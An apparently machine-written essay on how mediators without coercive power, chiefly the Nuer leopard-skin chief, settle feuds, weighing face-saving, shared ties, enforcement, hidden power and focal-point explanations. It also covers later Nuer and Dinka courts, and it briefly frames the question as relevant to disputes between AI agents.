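# Mediators without coercive power: how stateless societies settle feuds, and what this suggests for AI agents

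## What these mediators are, and five explanations of their success

A stateless society has no central body that can enforce judgments on everyone in it. Many such societies have existed, some inside the borders of states whose courts and police hardly reached them. When one man kills another in such a society, the dead man's relatives commonly feel bound to avenge him, and the feud can last for years. In many places a third party ends the feud by arranging a payment, although he cannot force anyone to do anything.

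The best-known example comes from the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan. Evans-Pritchard (1940), in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, described what usually happens when one man kills another. There is no court to try the killer. He goes at once to the home of a ritual specialist whom Europeans called the leopard-skin chief, where the dead man's relatives are not allowed to attack him. Over the next few months the chief gets the killer's relatives to agree to pay compensation in cattle, persuades the dead man's relatives to accept it, and delivers the cattle himself. He has no soldiers and does not rule on who was in the right. In *The Nuer* (1940), Evans-Pritchard admits that he attended such talks only once, in unusual circumstances, so this general account rests mostly on what Nuer told him.

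A similar question arises for AI agents, meaning programs that act on someone's behalf with some freedom to choose how. Two agents working for different owners can make a deal and then disagree about it, and there may be no company or court with authority over both that can act in time. If mediators who can only talk have settled disputes among people with no common enforcer, it matters why they succeeded, because an agent may have no honour to protect and no relatives on the other side.

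### Feud, compensation and the third party

A feud is a state of hostility between two kin groups after a killing, in which the victim's kin have a claim to vengeance or compensation. Compensation, also called bloodwealth, is the livestock, money or other goods that the killer's kin pay to end the feud. Among the Nuer the customary sum was forty to fifty head of cattle. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer recognised such claims only within a tribe. A killing between tribes meant war, and nobody offered or expected cattle. Feuding groups therefore already share some rules, including one about how to end the feud, and the mediator starts with two sides who know roughly how much compensation is expected.

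Self-help means enforcing one's own claim by force or the threat of force, with the backing of kin. A Nuer who wanted what he was owed usually went to the debtor's homestead and took the man's cattle, and a debtor who resisted risked a killing and a feud. So although the mediator had no coercive power, the disputants and their kin could still use force. Evans-Pritchard thought people paid compensation chiefly because they feared that the injured man and his kin would turn to violence.

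A mediator is a third party who helps the sides reach a settlement and has no power to impose one. An arbitrator is a third party whom the sides ask for a decision, which may or may not be enforceable. Modern commercial practice has much the same division: according to *Cross Border Mediation*, an article on international business disputes, a mediator never imposes a decision, whereas a judge or an arbitrator does. The leopard-skin chief sometimes came close to arbitrating. In a quarrel over a cow he and the elders might give an opinion on the merits, but it stood only if both sides agreed to it. After a killing he gave no opinion at all, and Evans-Pritchard says it would not have occurred to Nuer to want one. (He uses the word "arbitration" for both procedures, so his wording is no guide to which of them he means.)

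A mediator differs from a judge in what happens when somebody refuses. A man who ignores a court order will eventually face an official with the right to take his property or lock him up. If he turns a mediator away, he returns to the feud and to whatever his enemies, neighbours and relatives choose to do. Some settlements add a guarantor, who pledges his own standing or property that one side will keep its word. Bedouin settlements often use guarantors, and the jirga, the assembly in which Pashtun men of Afghanistan and Pakistan settle disputes, has some means of enforcement of its own. Both cases involve more force than the Nuer one appears to.

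### Five explanations

This section gives five explanations of why two armed families would listen to such a man. They overlap, and more than one may apply to the same settlement, but we can distinguish them because each predicts observations that the others do not.

Perhaps a mediator lets people save face, because yielding to the mediator looks less weak than yielding to an opponent. A Nuer family that readily took cattle for a dead brother would look unwilling to fight for him. So the close relatives refuse, the chief presses them and may threaten a curse, and they finally accept, saying they do so only to honour the chief. Evans-Pritchard saw this as a convention whose stages everyone knew in advance. If he was right, an offer of cattle brought by a mediator should succeed where the same offer from the killer's relatives would fail. Families should refuse in public even when they have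 already decided to accept. The mediator should also matter less where taking payment carries no shame or nobody is watching.

Another possibility is that mediators get the credit for a peace that both sides already wanted. People who share pastures and in-laws can hardly live together during a feud, and every further killing harms both families. In *The Peace in the Feud* (1955), the British anthropologist Max Gluckman drew on this point and the Nuer material to propose that a society's customs first divide people and then bring them together again. As Okamura restates the mechanism against a rival reading in *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, an exchange with Glickman, a man's loyalties to kin, in-laws and neighbours conflict with one another. He cannot give any one group his full support, so the dispute has trouble spreading.

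If shared ties explain why mediators succeed, feuds should be easier to settle where ties are closer, and the mediator's skill should make little difference. The Nuer evidence fits the first prediction. Evans-Pritchard found that feuds grew harder to settle as structural distance increased, meaning how far apart two groups stand in kinship, residence and political allegiance. People within a village settled quickly, while large sections of a tribe often did not settle at all. He warns that the ease of settlement among neighbours does not mean that they were less angry. But he also gives a second explanation for the pattern. People can use force to press their claims only when they live within easy striking distance of one another, so the fear of violence fades with distance, as does the wish for peace. Separating the two explanations would require evidence from groups with many ties that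 live too far apart to attack each other, or from close neighbours with few ties.

The enforcement explanation is that settlements hold because people other than the mediator coerce the killer's family into paying. A Nuer settlement was a promise to pay in instalments. The families held the ceremonies of atonement once some twenty cattle had arrived, and the rest might take years. After the mediator had gone home, the killer's relatives might keep paying because a guarantor stood to lose his own property, or because neighbours would shun a family that cheated. The creditors could also collect the cattle themselves, and Evans-Pritchard reports that Nuer often seized the last cattle of a homicide payment in the pastures. If this explanation is right, agreements with guarantors should last longer than agreements without them, and strong families should collect more of what they are owed than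 weak ones. Agreements should break down more often during payment than during the talks, and mostly where nobody can reach the defaulter. Who mediates should hardly matter.

Another possible explanation is that mediators said to lack coercive power do have some, through wealth, allies or a curse that people fear. The Ifugao, a highland people of the northern Philippines, provide some support for this. Their go-between had no authority to decide anything, but *The Ifugao*, a study of their life without government, describes how he could seek out an accused man who ran away or turned defiant and, with his war knife on display, make him take part in the talks. The study treats this as a kind of police authority, and as a reason why people preferred an eminent headhunter for the job. The go-between could therefore use the threat of force to make a man listen, but this did not make him pay.

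If mediators succeed because of hidden power, most of them should be rich, feared or well connected, and the more powerful ones should settle more disputes, including some in which one side would rather have fought on. The terms should also reflect the mediators' own interests. The Nuer chief fits this explanation badly. He usually came from a lineage outside the tribe's dominant clan, he had no strong body of kin behind him, and people treated him in daily life like anyone else. Some chiefs, however, were also leading elders with herds and followers, and only these had influence outside ritual matters. A fair test would be whether they settled more feuds than the other chiefs.

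The curse is harder to judge. Evans-Pritchard never saw a chief use his power to curse and concluded that the threat was part of the ceremony. But a threat that people truly fear seldom has to be carried out, so curses would be rare whether or not people feared them. He also observed that no pressure from a chief could quickly settle a feud between the larger sections of the tribe. This is stronger evidence against a feared curse, which should work at any distance, but it is not decisive because a chief's ritual role seldom extended beyond one section.

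The last explanation comes from economics and law, and it does not depend on honour or on fear of the mediator. Two sides in a dispute, A and B, are often in the position that game theorists call Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Each would like to insist while the other yields, and both do worst if both insist. There are two stable outcomes, one in which A yields and one in which B does, and the danger is that the two sides aim for different ones. Suppose a third party says in front of both that A should yield. A now expects B to stand firm, so A does better to yield, and B, expecting that, does better to stand firm. Both sides now have reason to do what the third party said, even though no one would punish them for ignoring it. *The Expressive Power of Adjudication* uses this idea, together with the point that a third party's statement can also signal information, to explain why people comply with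 tribunals that have no sanctions. *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a talk by the legal scholar Richard McAdams, gives his example of a one-way traffic sign, which would guide drivers even if no police officer ever stood beside it.

Experiments support the general idea. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005), McAdams and Nadler had people play a Hawk/Dove game and found that messages from a third party influenced their choices even though their interests conflicted. In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, they report that a legal rule changed behaviour in a property dispute only when the situation had an element of coordination. For feuds, this suggests that a mediator should have influence where both sides would lose by fighting on and neither is sure what the other will do, but little influence where one side prefers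 to fight whatever the other does. His prestige should matter less than whether both sides hear him and know that the other has heard.

The mediator may also simply pass on facts. Before the Nuer chief went to the bereaved family, he found out what cattle the killer's relatives owned and that they were prepared to pay. This spares the bereaved the risk of agreeing to a payment that never comes. Custom fixed the price within narrow limits, so he probably had less need to supply a figure than to assure the family that the other side would pay.

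### Why a high rate of settlement proves little

How often mediators succeed depends on whether success means an agreement, full payment or lasting peace. Among the Nuer, a bereaved family might accept a settlement in cattle within months and still be waiting for some of the animals years later. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that a feud never ends, even after full payment, and he thought that a settled feud between distant groups could break out again at any time.

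A second difficulty is selection, because disputes reach a mediator, or reach him at a serious stage, mostly when both sides are ready to settle. Suppose that in fifty of a hundred killings both families are ready for peace, and nine in ten of these cases would settle with or without help. In the other fifty at least one family wants revenge, and only one in ten settles. If all the ready families go to a mediator and none of the others do, 90 per cent of his cases settle, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. He would appear to raise the settlement rate by eighty percentage points even though he had no effect.

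The Nuer material has this problem in an extreme form. Evans-Pritchard states that the chief could intervene successfully only if both parties wanted the affair settled, and that no feud could be settled without a chief. If both statements hold, every settled feud had both a mediator and two willing families, and there are no feuds settled without a chief to compare them with. The chief's timing adds to the problem, since he waited until the mourning ceremony was over and tempers had cooled before intervening.

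Mediators also choose their cases. Each settlement earned an Ifugao go-between fees and built his reputation, so he had good reason to avoid hopeless cases. When he gave up on a case, he declared a truce, usually of fourteen days, so that he could withdraw without harming his reputation. Violence after the truce did not count against him. His own record of his successes would therefore make him look very successful.

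Selection can also make an outside mediator look less effective than he is, if neighbours settle small grievances among themselves and bring him only the bitter cases.

None of this shows that mediators are useless. Two families may both want peace but stay at war because neither can risk asking first, so their readiness is necessary for a settlement but not sufficient. The explanations from face and from coordination both describe this situation, and the success rate among mediated cases cannot test them. A count that starts from all killings, including those no mediator handled, comes closer to testing them, especially if it compares feuds at the same structural distance. A case in which mediators became available or unavailable for reasons unrelated to the feud is better still. Experiments can remove selection altogether by assigning mediators at random, but their participants are dividing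 small sums of money rather than settling a killing.

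## The Nuer leopard-skin chief as Evans-Pritchard described him

To see what the chief added, it helps to follow a settlement from the killing onwards and note what each person stood to lose, because the number of feuds settled cannot show his contribution. Evans-Pritchard presents the procedure in *The Nuer* as the usual course of events, and most of what follows comes from what Nuer told him.

### From the killing to the payment

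Nuer men fought readily, over a cow, a goat that had eaten someone's millet, or a dance ornament borrowed without asking. Evans-Pritchard rarely saw a senior man without the marks of a club or spear. Men of the same village fought with clubs, because a death could split the village. In fights between villages they used spears, every grown man on both sides joined in, and several people might die before anyone could stop the fighting.

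A man who had killed another man hurried to a leopard-skin chief, partly for safety and partly because Nuer believed the dead man's blood had passed into the killer's body. He could not eat or drink until the chief let the blood out by cutting once or twice down the killer's arm from the shoulder with a fishing spear. The killer also brought a steer, a ram or a he-goat, which the chief sacrificed.

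From then until the settlement the killer lived as the chief's guest. The chief was sacred, and nobody could shed blood in his homestead. The dead man's kin came to watch the place from time to time and would have speared the killer if they had caught him outside, but they did not try very hard. Evans-Pritchard thought this was the general practice, although he allows that perhaps only men in serious danger took refuge. The arrangement probably suited the avengers too, because kinsmen who made no effort at revenge were disgraced, and the sanctuary gave them a respectable reason for not having killed the man yet.

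The asylum protected only the killer, though the avengers also had the right to kill his close relatives in the male line. (Sons of his mother's brother, mother's sister and father's sister were safe because they belonged to other lineages.) So the relatives who would have to provide the cattle were also in danger until the matter was settled.

The two families also could not eat or drink together, or use a dish the other side had used, even in the home of someone unrelated to either. The Nuer believed that anyone who broke this rule would die. A man normally ate in all the homesteads of his village, so the ban soon burdened neighbours who had nothing to do with the killing.

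The chief then waited until the mourning was over, usually for some weeks, and went first to the killer's relatives about their cattle. Evans-Pritchard thought they seldom refused to pay unless they lived very far from the avengers or the two groups already had several unsettled feuds, though he added that they might agree without intending to hand over every animal.

The chief visited the bereaved only after this. They usually refused, as honour required, while he kept arguing. Distant relatives on the father's side and relatives through women also advised the family to accept. Their kinship with the dead man gave them a right to speak, but they would receive none of the cattle, so nobody could suspect them of selling his life for cattle and they had no need to be stubborn. The close kin held out until the chief had run out of arguments, and then yielded in his honour.

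The relatives' advice meant that the chief never faced a united family, because some of its members were already arguing his case. They may have had their own reasons, since a distant relative who lived near the killer's people would have suffered from the ban on eating together without gaining anything from the compensation. Evans-Pritchard does not say how often this happened.

Custom in theory required forty to fifty cattle. The killer's people did not dare to bring them, so the chief drove them to the dead man's home. The family shared out some and used others to marry a wife in the dead man's name, so that he would have heirs. Once the killer's kin had handed over about twenty animals and the rites of atonement had been performed, they could go about without much fear of ambush. They were not fully safe until they had paid everything, and possibly not even then. If each side had lost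 a man, both still paid, perhaps twenty head each, because each ghost needed appeasing and each family had its honour to keep.

For his work the chief received two beasts and meat from the sacrifices, but he had to give one of the beasts to a kinsman who helped him. He was also expected to give the killer a cow towards the payment, and he had already fed him for weeks or longer. Evans-Pritchard says the chief often gained nothing. So unlike an Ifugao go-between, who earned fees, he had little reason to push a family into a bad bargain for his own profit.

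### The curse over the ox

A chief might make only a mild threat, telling the family that if they would not listen to him, he would not listen to them when they were in the same difficulty. If they were too obstinate, he could threaten to leave their homestead and curse them. To do this, Nuer told Evans-Pritchard, the chief took an ox, rubbed its back with ashes and began to speak to it. He said that if the family insisted on revenge, many of them would die in the attempt and their spears would miss their enemies. When he raised his own spear to kill the animal, one of the dead man's relatives caught his arm and cried, "No! Do not kill your ox. It is finished."

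Evans-Pritchard interprets the scene as a performance that the family wanted, in which they forced the chief to threaten them. By letting the threat go as far as it could, they showed everyone how much it took to make them give up their revenge, and they could then yield without dishonour. He compares the affair to a game, with rules about when to stand firm and when to give way at the last moment.

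Families may really have feared the chief's curse. The same informants said that if a family still refused to settle, the chief would take a short-horned ox, call on God, kill it and rub the hair off its head, so that the lineage might perish in pursuing its feud. Nuer also told stories of the terrible things curses had done. And the relative stopped the spear just before the dangerous act, which is also when a frightened man would have stopped it.

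Both readings require that some people thought the curse dangerous. A family that had already decided to settle could use the curse as an excuse only if others believed in it. The readings differ on whether the threat ever persuaded people who truly preferred revenge to settle.

A comparison within Nuer society supports Evans-Pritchard on this. Some men owned fetishes, which were objects with spirits. Nuer feared these so much that they would pay cattle for them, and a fetish owner could become the most influential man in his village. Evans-Pritchard was surprised by the fear and respect that neighbours sometimes showed such men, and he saw nothing like it in how people treated leopard-skin chiefs. If the chiefs' ritual power had inspired much fear, he would probably have noticed it.

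The chief also aimed his threat at the bereaved, to make them accept the cattle. Evans-Pritchard describes no similar curse to make a killer's family keep up its payments.

### Why the chief was usually an outsider

Only certain lineages supplied chiefs, and only some of their men took up the work. One Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that the Nuer had given these men leopard skins "to do the talking at sacrifices for homicide". Each tribe had a dominant clan, whose members counted as the original owners of the land and had slightly more prestige than others. The chiefs usually came from outside this clan. Most of the chiefs whose clans Evans-Pritchard could identify came from the Gaatleak and the Jimem, neither of which had aristocratic status anywhere.

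His explanation depends on how Nuer talked about quarrels between tribal sections, the territorial divisions of a tribe. They described such a quarrel as one between branches of the dominant clan, even though many people on each side belonged to other lineages. A chief from the dominant clan would have belonged to one of those branches, but a chief from outside the clan was a stranger living on the land and could act in whatever tribe he lived in.

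One custom supports the idea that a mediator should not be kin to the victim. When the dead man was himself a leopard-skin chief, the ceremonies of payment were performed not by another chief but by an aristocrat of the tribe, who would usually have been too close to serve as the outsider. Evans-Pritchard thinks this was probably because all chiefs counted as a sort of kin through the skin they wore, and could not marry into one another's families.

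But the rule about clans had exceptions. In parts of Eastern Gaajak, Gaawar and Leek, some chiefs were said to be aristocrats, members of the dominant clan. If chiefs were acceptable because they stood outside that clan, these chiefs should have had more trouble than the others, but Evans-Pritchard does not appear to have compared them. He says only that the pattern is "perhaps" significant.

### Quarrels over cattle, and five conditions

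Nuer also told him how a chief might help with lesser disputes. A man whose cow had been taken could ask the chief to go with him to request it back. The chief and some elders of his village first went to the claimant's home, where they drank beer, and then to the other man's village with people from the claimant's side. The chief's sanctity made an attack on the party unlikely. Everyone sat in a cattle byre while the claimant put his case, the other man tried to justify himself, and anybody who wished gave an opinion. The chief and the elders then withdrew to agree on a decision. If they decided for the claimant, he later gave the chief a young steer or a ram, unless he was too poor.

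Neighbours in a dispute could instead go straight to a chief's homestead and lay their spears on the ground in his byre. Once he and the elders had decided, the winner handed his spear to the chief, who either gave it to a friend or spat on it and returned it.

Evans-Pritchard lists five elements in a settlement of this kind:

1. The disputants want to settle.
2. The chief's person is sacred, and mediation is his traditional role.
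3. Everyone discusses the matter fully and freely, until most of those present agree.
4. A man feels that he can give way to the chief and elders without the loss of dignity that giving way to his opponent would bring.
5. The losing side recognises that the other side has a just case.

The fifth was less demanding than it sounds. A Nuer rarely denied what he had done. He argued that he had done it in return for some earlier wrong, so settling a dispute usually meant balancing claims. An officer with long experience in Africa told Evans-Pritchard that Nuer defendants very seldom lied before government tribunals. A chief who heard a quarrel over a cow therefore seldom had to find out what had happened, which is a large part of a judge's work.

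Still, the list describes settlements that worked, and without failures to compare them with, we can't tell which of the five were necessary and which were merely common. Success seems to have depended mostly on the parties. When two people want to settle and one admits that the other has a good case, much of the mediator's work is already done. If one party refused a decision, the chief could hand him the leopard skin, which amounted to a curse, and the man had to give him a gift before the chief would take it back. Evans-Pritchard thought this probably happened only when everyone else, including the man's own elders, had already agreed.

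The Nuer had a more specialized mediator, called the chief of the mats, for disputes over a wife's death in her first pregnancy or in childbirth. They held the husband responsible for such a death, and the cattle he had paid for the marriage became compensation. The chief of the mats mediated when the families disagreed about the circumstances or the number of animals. He held no other office and was not an important person. Compensation was easy to obtain in these cases because the wife's father already had the cattle. This plausibly made the mediator's job easier, but the families were also in-laws and unlikely to fight, so the example cannot isolate the effect of holding the goods in advance.

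### Distance, and the fear of violence

A Nuer tribe usually had more than 5,000 people, and the largest had 30,000 to 45,000. Each tribe was divided into primary sections, these into secondary sections, and those into tertiary sections, each made up of a number of villages. As the structural distance between killer and victim grew, compensation went from being a practical necessity to something people merely agreed ought to happen.

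| Killer and victim | What usually followed, by Evans-Pritchard's account |
|---|---|
| Close paternal relatives, such as cousins | Quick settlement, for about twenty cattle |
| Same village, or villages near each other | The killer's side often gave a cow at once as a pledge; settlement came soon |
| Different tertiary sections | People made an effort to end the feud, but unsettled feuds piled up |
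| Different secondary sections | Little chance of revenge except in a general fight, and less felt need for mediation |
| Different primary sections | People said that cattle were due but felt no great need to pay |
| Different tribes | War, with no offer or expectation of compensation |

People in villages close to each other had ways to ease a dispute before a chief came. After a spearing, the attacker's village sent the wounded man's people the spear, so that they could treat it with magic, and a sheep for sacrifice. Evans-Pritchard thought that after this courtesy the family would probably accept cattle as compensation without great reluctance, even if the man died. Because the gesture passed directly between the two sides, it is some evidence that an offer from the other side need not humiliate people who still have to live with each other.

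Evans-Pritchard attributes payment to the threat of force. "The club and the spear are the sanctions of rights," he writes, and a member of a strong lineage was in a better position than a member of a weak one. A man's kin would support him with force only if he was in the right, but a man from a weak lineage would probably not be paid even if his claim was just.

Nuer could recite a tariff for injuries, such as ten cattle for a broken leg or skull, ten for an eye, and two for a girl's broken teeth. Evans-Pritchard recorded no case in which anyone received such a payment, except from a government court. The indemnity for adultery was five cows and an ox, but he found that husbands very seldom got it. These customary rates, including the forty or fifty cattle for a homicide, are therefore poor evidence of what people paid. He does not say how many killings led to payment or how much of the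 payment was delivered.

Payment did not wipe out the killing. The chief told everyone at the settlement that the matter was over, but everyone knew the saying that "a feud never ends". At the sacrifices, the dead man's family told his ghost that they had accepted cattle and would use them to marry him a wife, and promised to avenge him properly with the spear one day. When the bride came, his kinsmen rubbed her with ashes and prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. Nuer called such a boy a child of the feud. The cattle that bought peace thus also paid for a marriage meant to produce the next avenger. For years afterwards, close kin of the killer and the dead man avoided each other, especially at dances, where a chance knock could start a fight.

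But Evans-Pritchard applies the saying only to feuds between tribal sections, where a settled feud and an unsettled one were not very different. Settlements among neighbours usually lasted, and after a payment within a clan, people said they had returned to kinship.

### What he saw and what Nuer told him

In the introduction to *The Nuer*, Evans-Pritchard says that his description rests almost entirely on direct observation and that he had no regular informants. His account of how killings were settled is an exception, since he sat in on only one negotiation, an unusual one. He never saw a chief settle a quarrel over cattle and thought it happened very rarely. In a year of living closely with Nuer, he never heard a case come before any person or body.

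Evans-Pritchard's account is therefore a general description of how a settlement should go, based on what Nuer told him. It doesn't follow any single killing from the fight to the final payment of cattle. People tend to tidy their own customs when they describe them, and the ox and the caught spear make the kind of scene that people embellish, although several people told him much the same thing.

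Evans-Pritchard did see elders on both sides prevent a fight between villages, and he judged that they would have achieved little if the young men had been eager to fight. He also saw how people behaved towards chiefs from day to day, and he saw quarrels over cattle within villages end, with no chief involved, when one man gave way because of his relationship to the other.

The timing of Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork also matters, because he worked in the 1930s, when fear of the government already held people back from fighting. In his shorter essay on the Nuer, he notes that British military operations between 1928 and 1930 broke their resistance and brought them under effective administration. In one cattle camp he visited, officials had taken hostages to force the people to hand over two prophets. He writes that chiefs "to-day" had no authority from their power to curse, which leaves open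 that they once had some. But he also cites British officers who reported as early as 1902 and 1903 that they could find nobody with enough authority to govern through. Those officers could easily have missed a man who only persuaded, because they were looking for men who gave orders.

Evans-Pritchard's theory may also have shaped his description of the chief. In *Kinship and Credit among the Nuer*, Glickman calls Evans-Pritchard's book more an interpretation than the description its subtitle promises, and finds it hard to separate out the descriptive material. Evans-Pritchard believed that feuds kept the sections of a tribe apart while the means of settling them kept the tribe from breaking up, and he presents the chief as the mechanism for this balance. A chief with ambitions, allies and a following would not have fitted this account well.

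### Did the chief have wealth and allies?

Peter Greuel argued in 1971 that the chief did have power, which came from his wealth in cattle and from his allies. Haight published a reply in 1972. The question is partly how to read *The Nuer*, which contains material that supports both sides.

The expense of the job supports Greuel's view. A chief had to house and feed a killer until the settlement and was expected to give him a cow, but could keep only one beast in return. A poor man could hardly have done this often. Evans-Pritchard describes the Nuer social leader, the kind of man people called a bull, in rather similar terms. Such a man needed enough cattle to entertain guests and to attract young kinsmen to live in his byre, and ritual powers often helped raise him above others.

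Evans-Pritchard also overstates his case in one place. He writes that wealth made no difference among Nuer, who envied a man with many cattle but treated him like anyone else. Yet two pages earlier he lists wealth in cattle among the things that made a leader whose opinion others readily accepted. Both remarks could be true if wealth led people to listen to a man but not to obey him. Even then, wealth made a difference, and being listened to matters a great deal for a mediator.

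On the other hand, the chief lacked strong kin and usually did not belong to the dominant clan. If only the chiefs who were also social leaders had influence beyond their ritual work, the other chiefs did their work without it.

It is also unclear what a chief's allies would have done. In Evans-Pritchard's account, the pressure on the bereaved comes from their own relatives. He describes no chief whose followers threatened a family into taking cattle or forced a killer's kin to hand cattle over. Even a leading elder could not command his village. When an elder decided to do something, the others followed if it suited them.

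Wealth may well have made some chiefs better at settling feuds. A prosperous chief could shelter a killer for longer and more easily spare the cow that the killer's family lacked, and people would have listened to him. These advantages do not amount to force, or to the kind of power that would refute Evans-Pritchard's main claim. Going further would require a list of chiefs with their herds, their kin and the feuds they settled, which he does not supply.

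### Gluckman and the ties across the feud

Gluckman accepted most of Evans-Pritchard's facts but credited settlements to the ties among the people around the feud. In "The Peace in the Feud", he argues that conflicting loyalties hold people back from violence, and the Nuer material fits this argument. A man could not marry within his own clan, so his wife, mother and in-laws all came from other clans. Male-line relatives did not all live together, so an avenger might have neighbours among the people he was supposed to attack. These neighbours and in-laws had good reason to press for a settlement.

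Evans-Pritchard compares the ties of kinship, marriage, age-group and economic interest between sections to elastic, which stretches during a feud but always pulls the communities back together. Nuer told him that a feud was unlikely to develop between two groups that had often intermarried. In village quarrels over cattle, at least, he saw men give way without a chief or open threats, and he judged that they did so because of kinship.

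Evans-Pritchard's account also poses a difficulty for Gluckman, because the people with the most ties fought the most. Fights were most common within a village and between neighbouring villages, and Evans-Pritchard concluded that the more contacts the members of a group had with one another, the stronger the opposition between its parts. Shared ties therefore did little to prevent quarrels, although they helped end them sooner. Some ties also spread the fighting. Men went to dances in war formation with the rest of their village, including those with in-laws on the other side, and if someone attacked one of them over a feud, the others had to help him.

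The argument that ties bring peace could be tested by comparing Nuer tribes in different places, though Gluckman did not pursue this. In his shorter essay Evans-Pritchard explains that the Lou, an eastern tribe, were so short of water and pasture in the dry season that distant groups had to move widely and camp near one another, so they learned some forbearance. Western tribes usually had enough water for their villages to keep to themselves. If ties bring peace, feuds between Lou sections should have been easier to settle than those between western sections of similar size. Evans-Pritchard gives no figures for feuds in either area, and the eastern tribes differed in other ways, including their size and recent history of conquest.

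Another problem is the meaning of "peace". Gluckman also put the argument into a book, *Custom and Conflict in Africa*, which began as six talks on BBC radio. A piece in Times Higher Education recalls that the talks were printed exactly as he gave them, which explains why he left words such as "conflict" and "cohesion" to the common sense of his readers. Almost any outcome can fit a loose notion of cohesion. Even a feud that lasts decades may count if one looks at a wide enough area or a long enough time. Evans-Pritchard describes an outcome that does not fit. When feuds between two large sections stayed open so long that people no longer felt they ought to settle them, the tribe tended to split in two, and a killing across the new boundary then led to war.

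Gluckman's argument also leaves a role for the chief. Ties explain why so many people around a killing wanted it settled, but not how a dead man's brother could accept cattle as compensation without looking like a coward, or who could go to the brother's homestead to suggest it. The killer's relatives could not even deliver the cattle safely. In-laws and distant cousins argued for peace from inside the family, but the family said it was yielding to the chief.

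## Nuer and Dinka settlements under courts, civil war and peace conferences

The leopard-skin chief had ritual standing but no power to compel anyone. In the decades after Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork, Nuer and their Dinka neighbours acquired courts that could make a family pay, and later lived through wars in which commanders denied that killing had any ritual consequences. Several things changed at once, so this history cannot isolate one cause. It does show how settlements fared when people could enforce payment but cared less about the ritual, and how they fared when enforcement weakened too.

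### Courts that could make people pay

After defeating the Nuer in 1929, the colonial government wanted men who would collect taxes, supply labour and keep order. Its officials tried working through existing leaders, found them unsatisfactory, and set up a hierarchy of government chiefs, from lineage headmen up to head chiefs. *Traditional Authority Study Report for Upper Nile Region* (Otim and Diu, 2005) describes how this system worked in three Nuer areas towards the end of Sudan's second civil war. Head chiefs heard homicide cases with the chiefs below them. The penalty for a deliberate killing was six years in prison plus 50 cattle if the killer used a spear, or 100 if the killer used a gun. Headmen then collected the cattle from the killer's kin.

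The leopard-skin chief lost his part in the negotiations but kept his ritual work. Hutchinson, an anthropologist who has worked among the Nuer since the 1980s, calls him the earth priest, which avoids confusing him with the government's chiefs. The earth priest still cleansed the killer and protected him until the hearing, and the court called the priest to testify. Government chiefs also used him to find out who was lying in civil cases. He laid down a cursed stick, and a litigant who refused to jump over it had in effect confessed. In Ayod some people had begun to avoid the test by saying they were Christians.

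Otim and Diu, relying on the historian Douglas Johnson, say that people had always feared the priest's power to curse the land, and that he often secured an agreement by threatening to use it. This contradicts Evans-Pritchard, who thought the threat was mostly for show. The litigants who refused to jump over the stick give Johnson's view some support, since they apparently believed in the curse when they had something to hide.

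With courts and prisons, compensation no longer depended on a family's willingness to pay, but payment did not always prevent revenge. During Otim and Diu's fieldwork, a man at a wedding near Leer recognised a guest as the brother of the man who had killed his own brother. The guest's family had already paid compensation for that killing, but the man took a spear from an old man sitting nearby and stabbed the guest, who pulled it out and stabbed him in return. Both died the next day. People blamed the guest for going there and said the earlier payment would simply be returned.

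The killing at Leer shows that full payment under a court's authority did not guarantee peace. But one case cannot show that courts made settlements less durable, because nobody counted how many feuds reopened before the courts existed.

### Cattle without reconciliation

The western Dinka of Gogrial, also cattle herders, had a similar experience. Before the courts, a master of the fishing spear, the Dinka counterpart of the earth priest, presided over the end of a feud. Members of both families threw an ox to the ground and speared it, and each family took half the meat. The master threatened spiritual punishment for anyone who reopened the quarrel. As among the Nuer, the compensation cattle went towards a wife for the dead man.

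The government made compensation part of the law but did not insist on the ceremony. A family that refused cattle and took revenge now broke the law, just as the killer had. The courts did not require the ox, or the cow that the master received for mediating, and the last of the thirty-one cattle went to the government. A family could therefore obey the court and accept the animals but remain unreconciled, leaving revenge to the dead man's children. By the 1940s Dinka were complaining that the courts decided cases long before people were ready to make peace, whereas the Nuer chief of the 1930s had waited for tempers to cool before raising the subject.

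Compensation for a killing also fell further behind bridewealth. Among the Ngok Dinka in 1951, compensation was twenty cattle and bridewealth about thirty. By 2013 a family in Gogrial received thirty-one cattle for a killing, while an ordinary marriage required between fifty and a hundred and government leaders were paying as many as four hundred. Oil money had allowed politicians and officers to build up huge herds after the peace of 2005, and thirty-one cattle were a small loss to a killer with kin that rich. Poor relatives had to help pay for killings that wealthier men had committed while raiding to enlarge their herds, and their reluctance gave the victim's family a further grievance.

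In 2012 Chief Madhol, one of the longest-serving chiefs in the area, said that compensation had lost its spiritual and legal meaning. He said the cattle were useful only for milk, and people spoke of the dead man as a gourd to drink from. Madhol's son wanted revenge for some recent killings, and Madhol agreed with him, though he was unhappy that he had no peaceful alternative to offer.

The payment Madhol complained about may have stopped working because the courts had separated it from the sacrifice, or just because it had become too small to buy a wife for the dead man. A case in which payments kept up with marriage prices but came without the sacrifice would help tell these explanations apart. The Nuer courts came closer to this, since 100 cattle for a gun killing was well above the minimum of about 35 for a marriage, but Otim and Diu do not say how much the family in the Leer case received.

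Some chiefs tried to keep cases away from harsher courts. After a run of clan fights in 2012, a state governor let a western Dinka paramount chief hear cases of unintentional killing. Intentional killings had to go to the High Court, which then favoured the death penalty, and the chief thought executions would only create more deaths to avenge. So he ruled that a raider who gave warning before opening fire had intended to take cattle, not to kill. This let him order compensation in cases that a judge would have called murder.

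### Pollution, guns and "government war"

A mediator without police needs some way of learning who the killer is. The Nuer believed that a victim's blood polluted his killer and put both the killer and his relatives in danger. Otim and Diu found that killers gave themselves up even when nobody had seen them, and that their relatives pressed them to do so. A priest who cleansed a killer and kept quiet about it was thought to share the danger, so he might report the killing himself.

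During the civil war that began in 1983, commanders of the southern rebel army, the Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA), argued against this belief. *Violence, legitimacy, and prophecy* (Hutchinson and Pendle, 2015) describes a distinction between "government war" and "homeland war", the local feuds and fights in which killing had always been dangerous to the killer. Riek Machar, a Nuer who commanded the SPLA among the western Nuer in the 1980s, argued that killings in a government war carried no pollution. According to Kane's *Ritual Formation of Peaceful Publics*, rebel leaders also argued that shooting a man lacked the spiritual consequences of spearing him, and they did not require their soldiers to undergo purification.

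If a soldier accepted this, he had no reason to see a priest, and his relatives had no reason to collect cattle. The chiefs' courts treated guns differently and set double compensation for a shooting. The war would have damaged compensation anyway, because so many men died that families did not have enough cattle to marry wives for all the dead.

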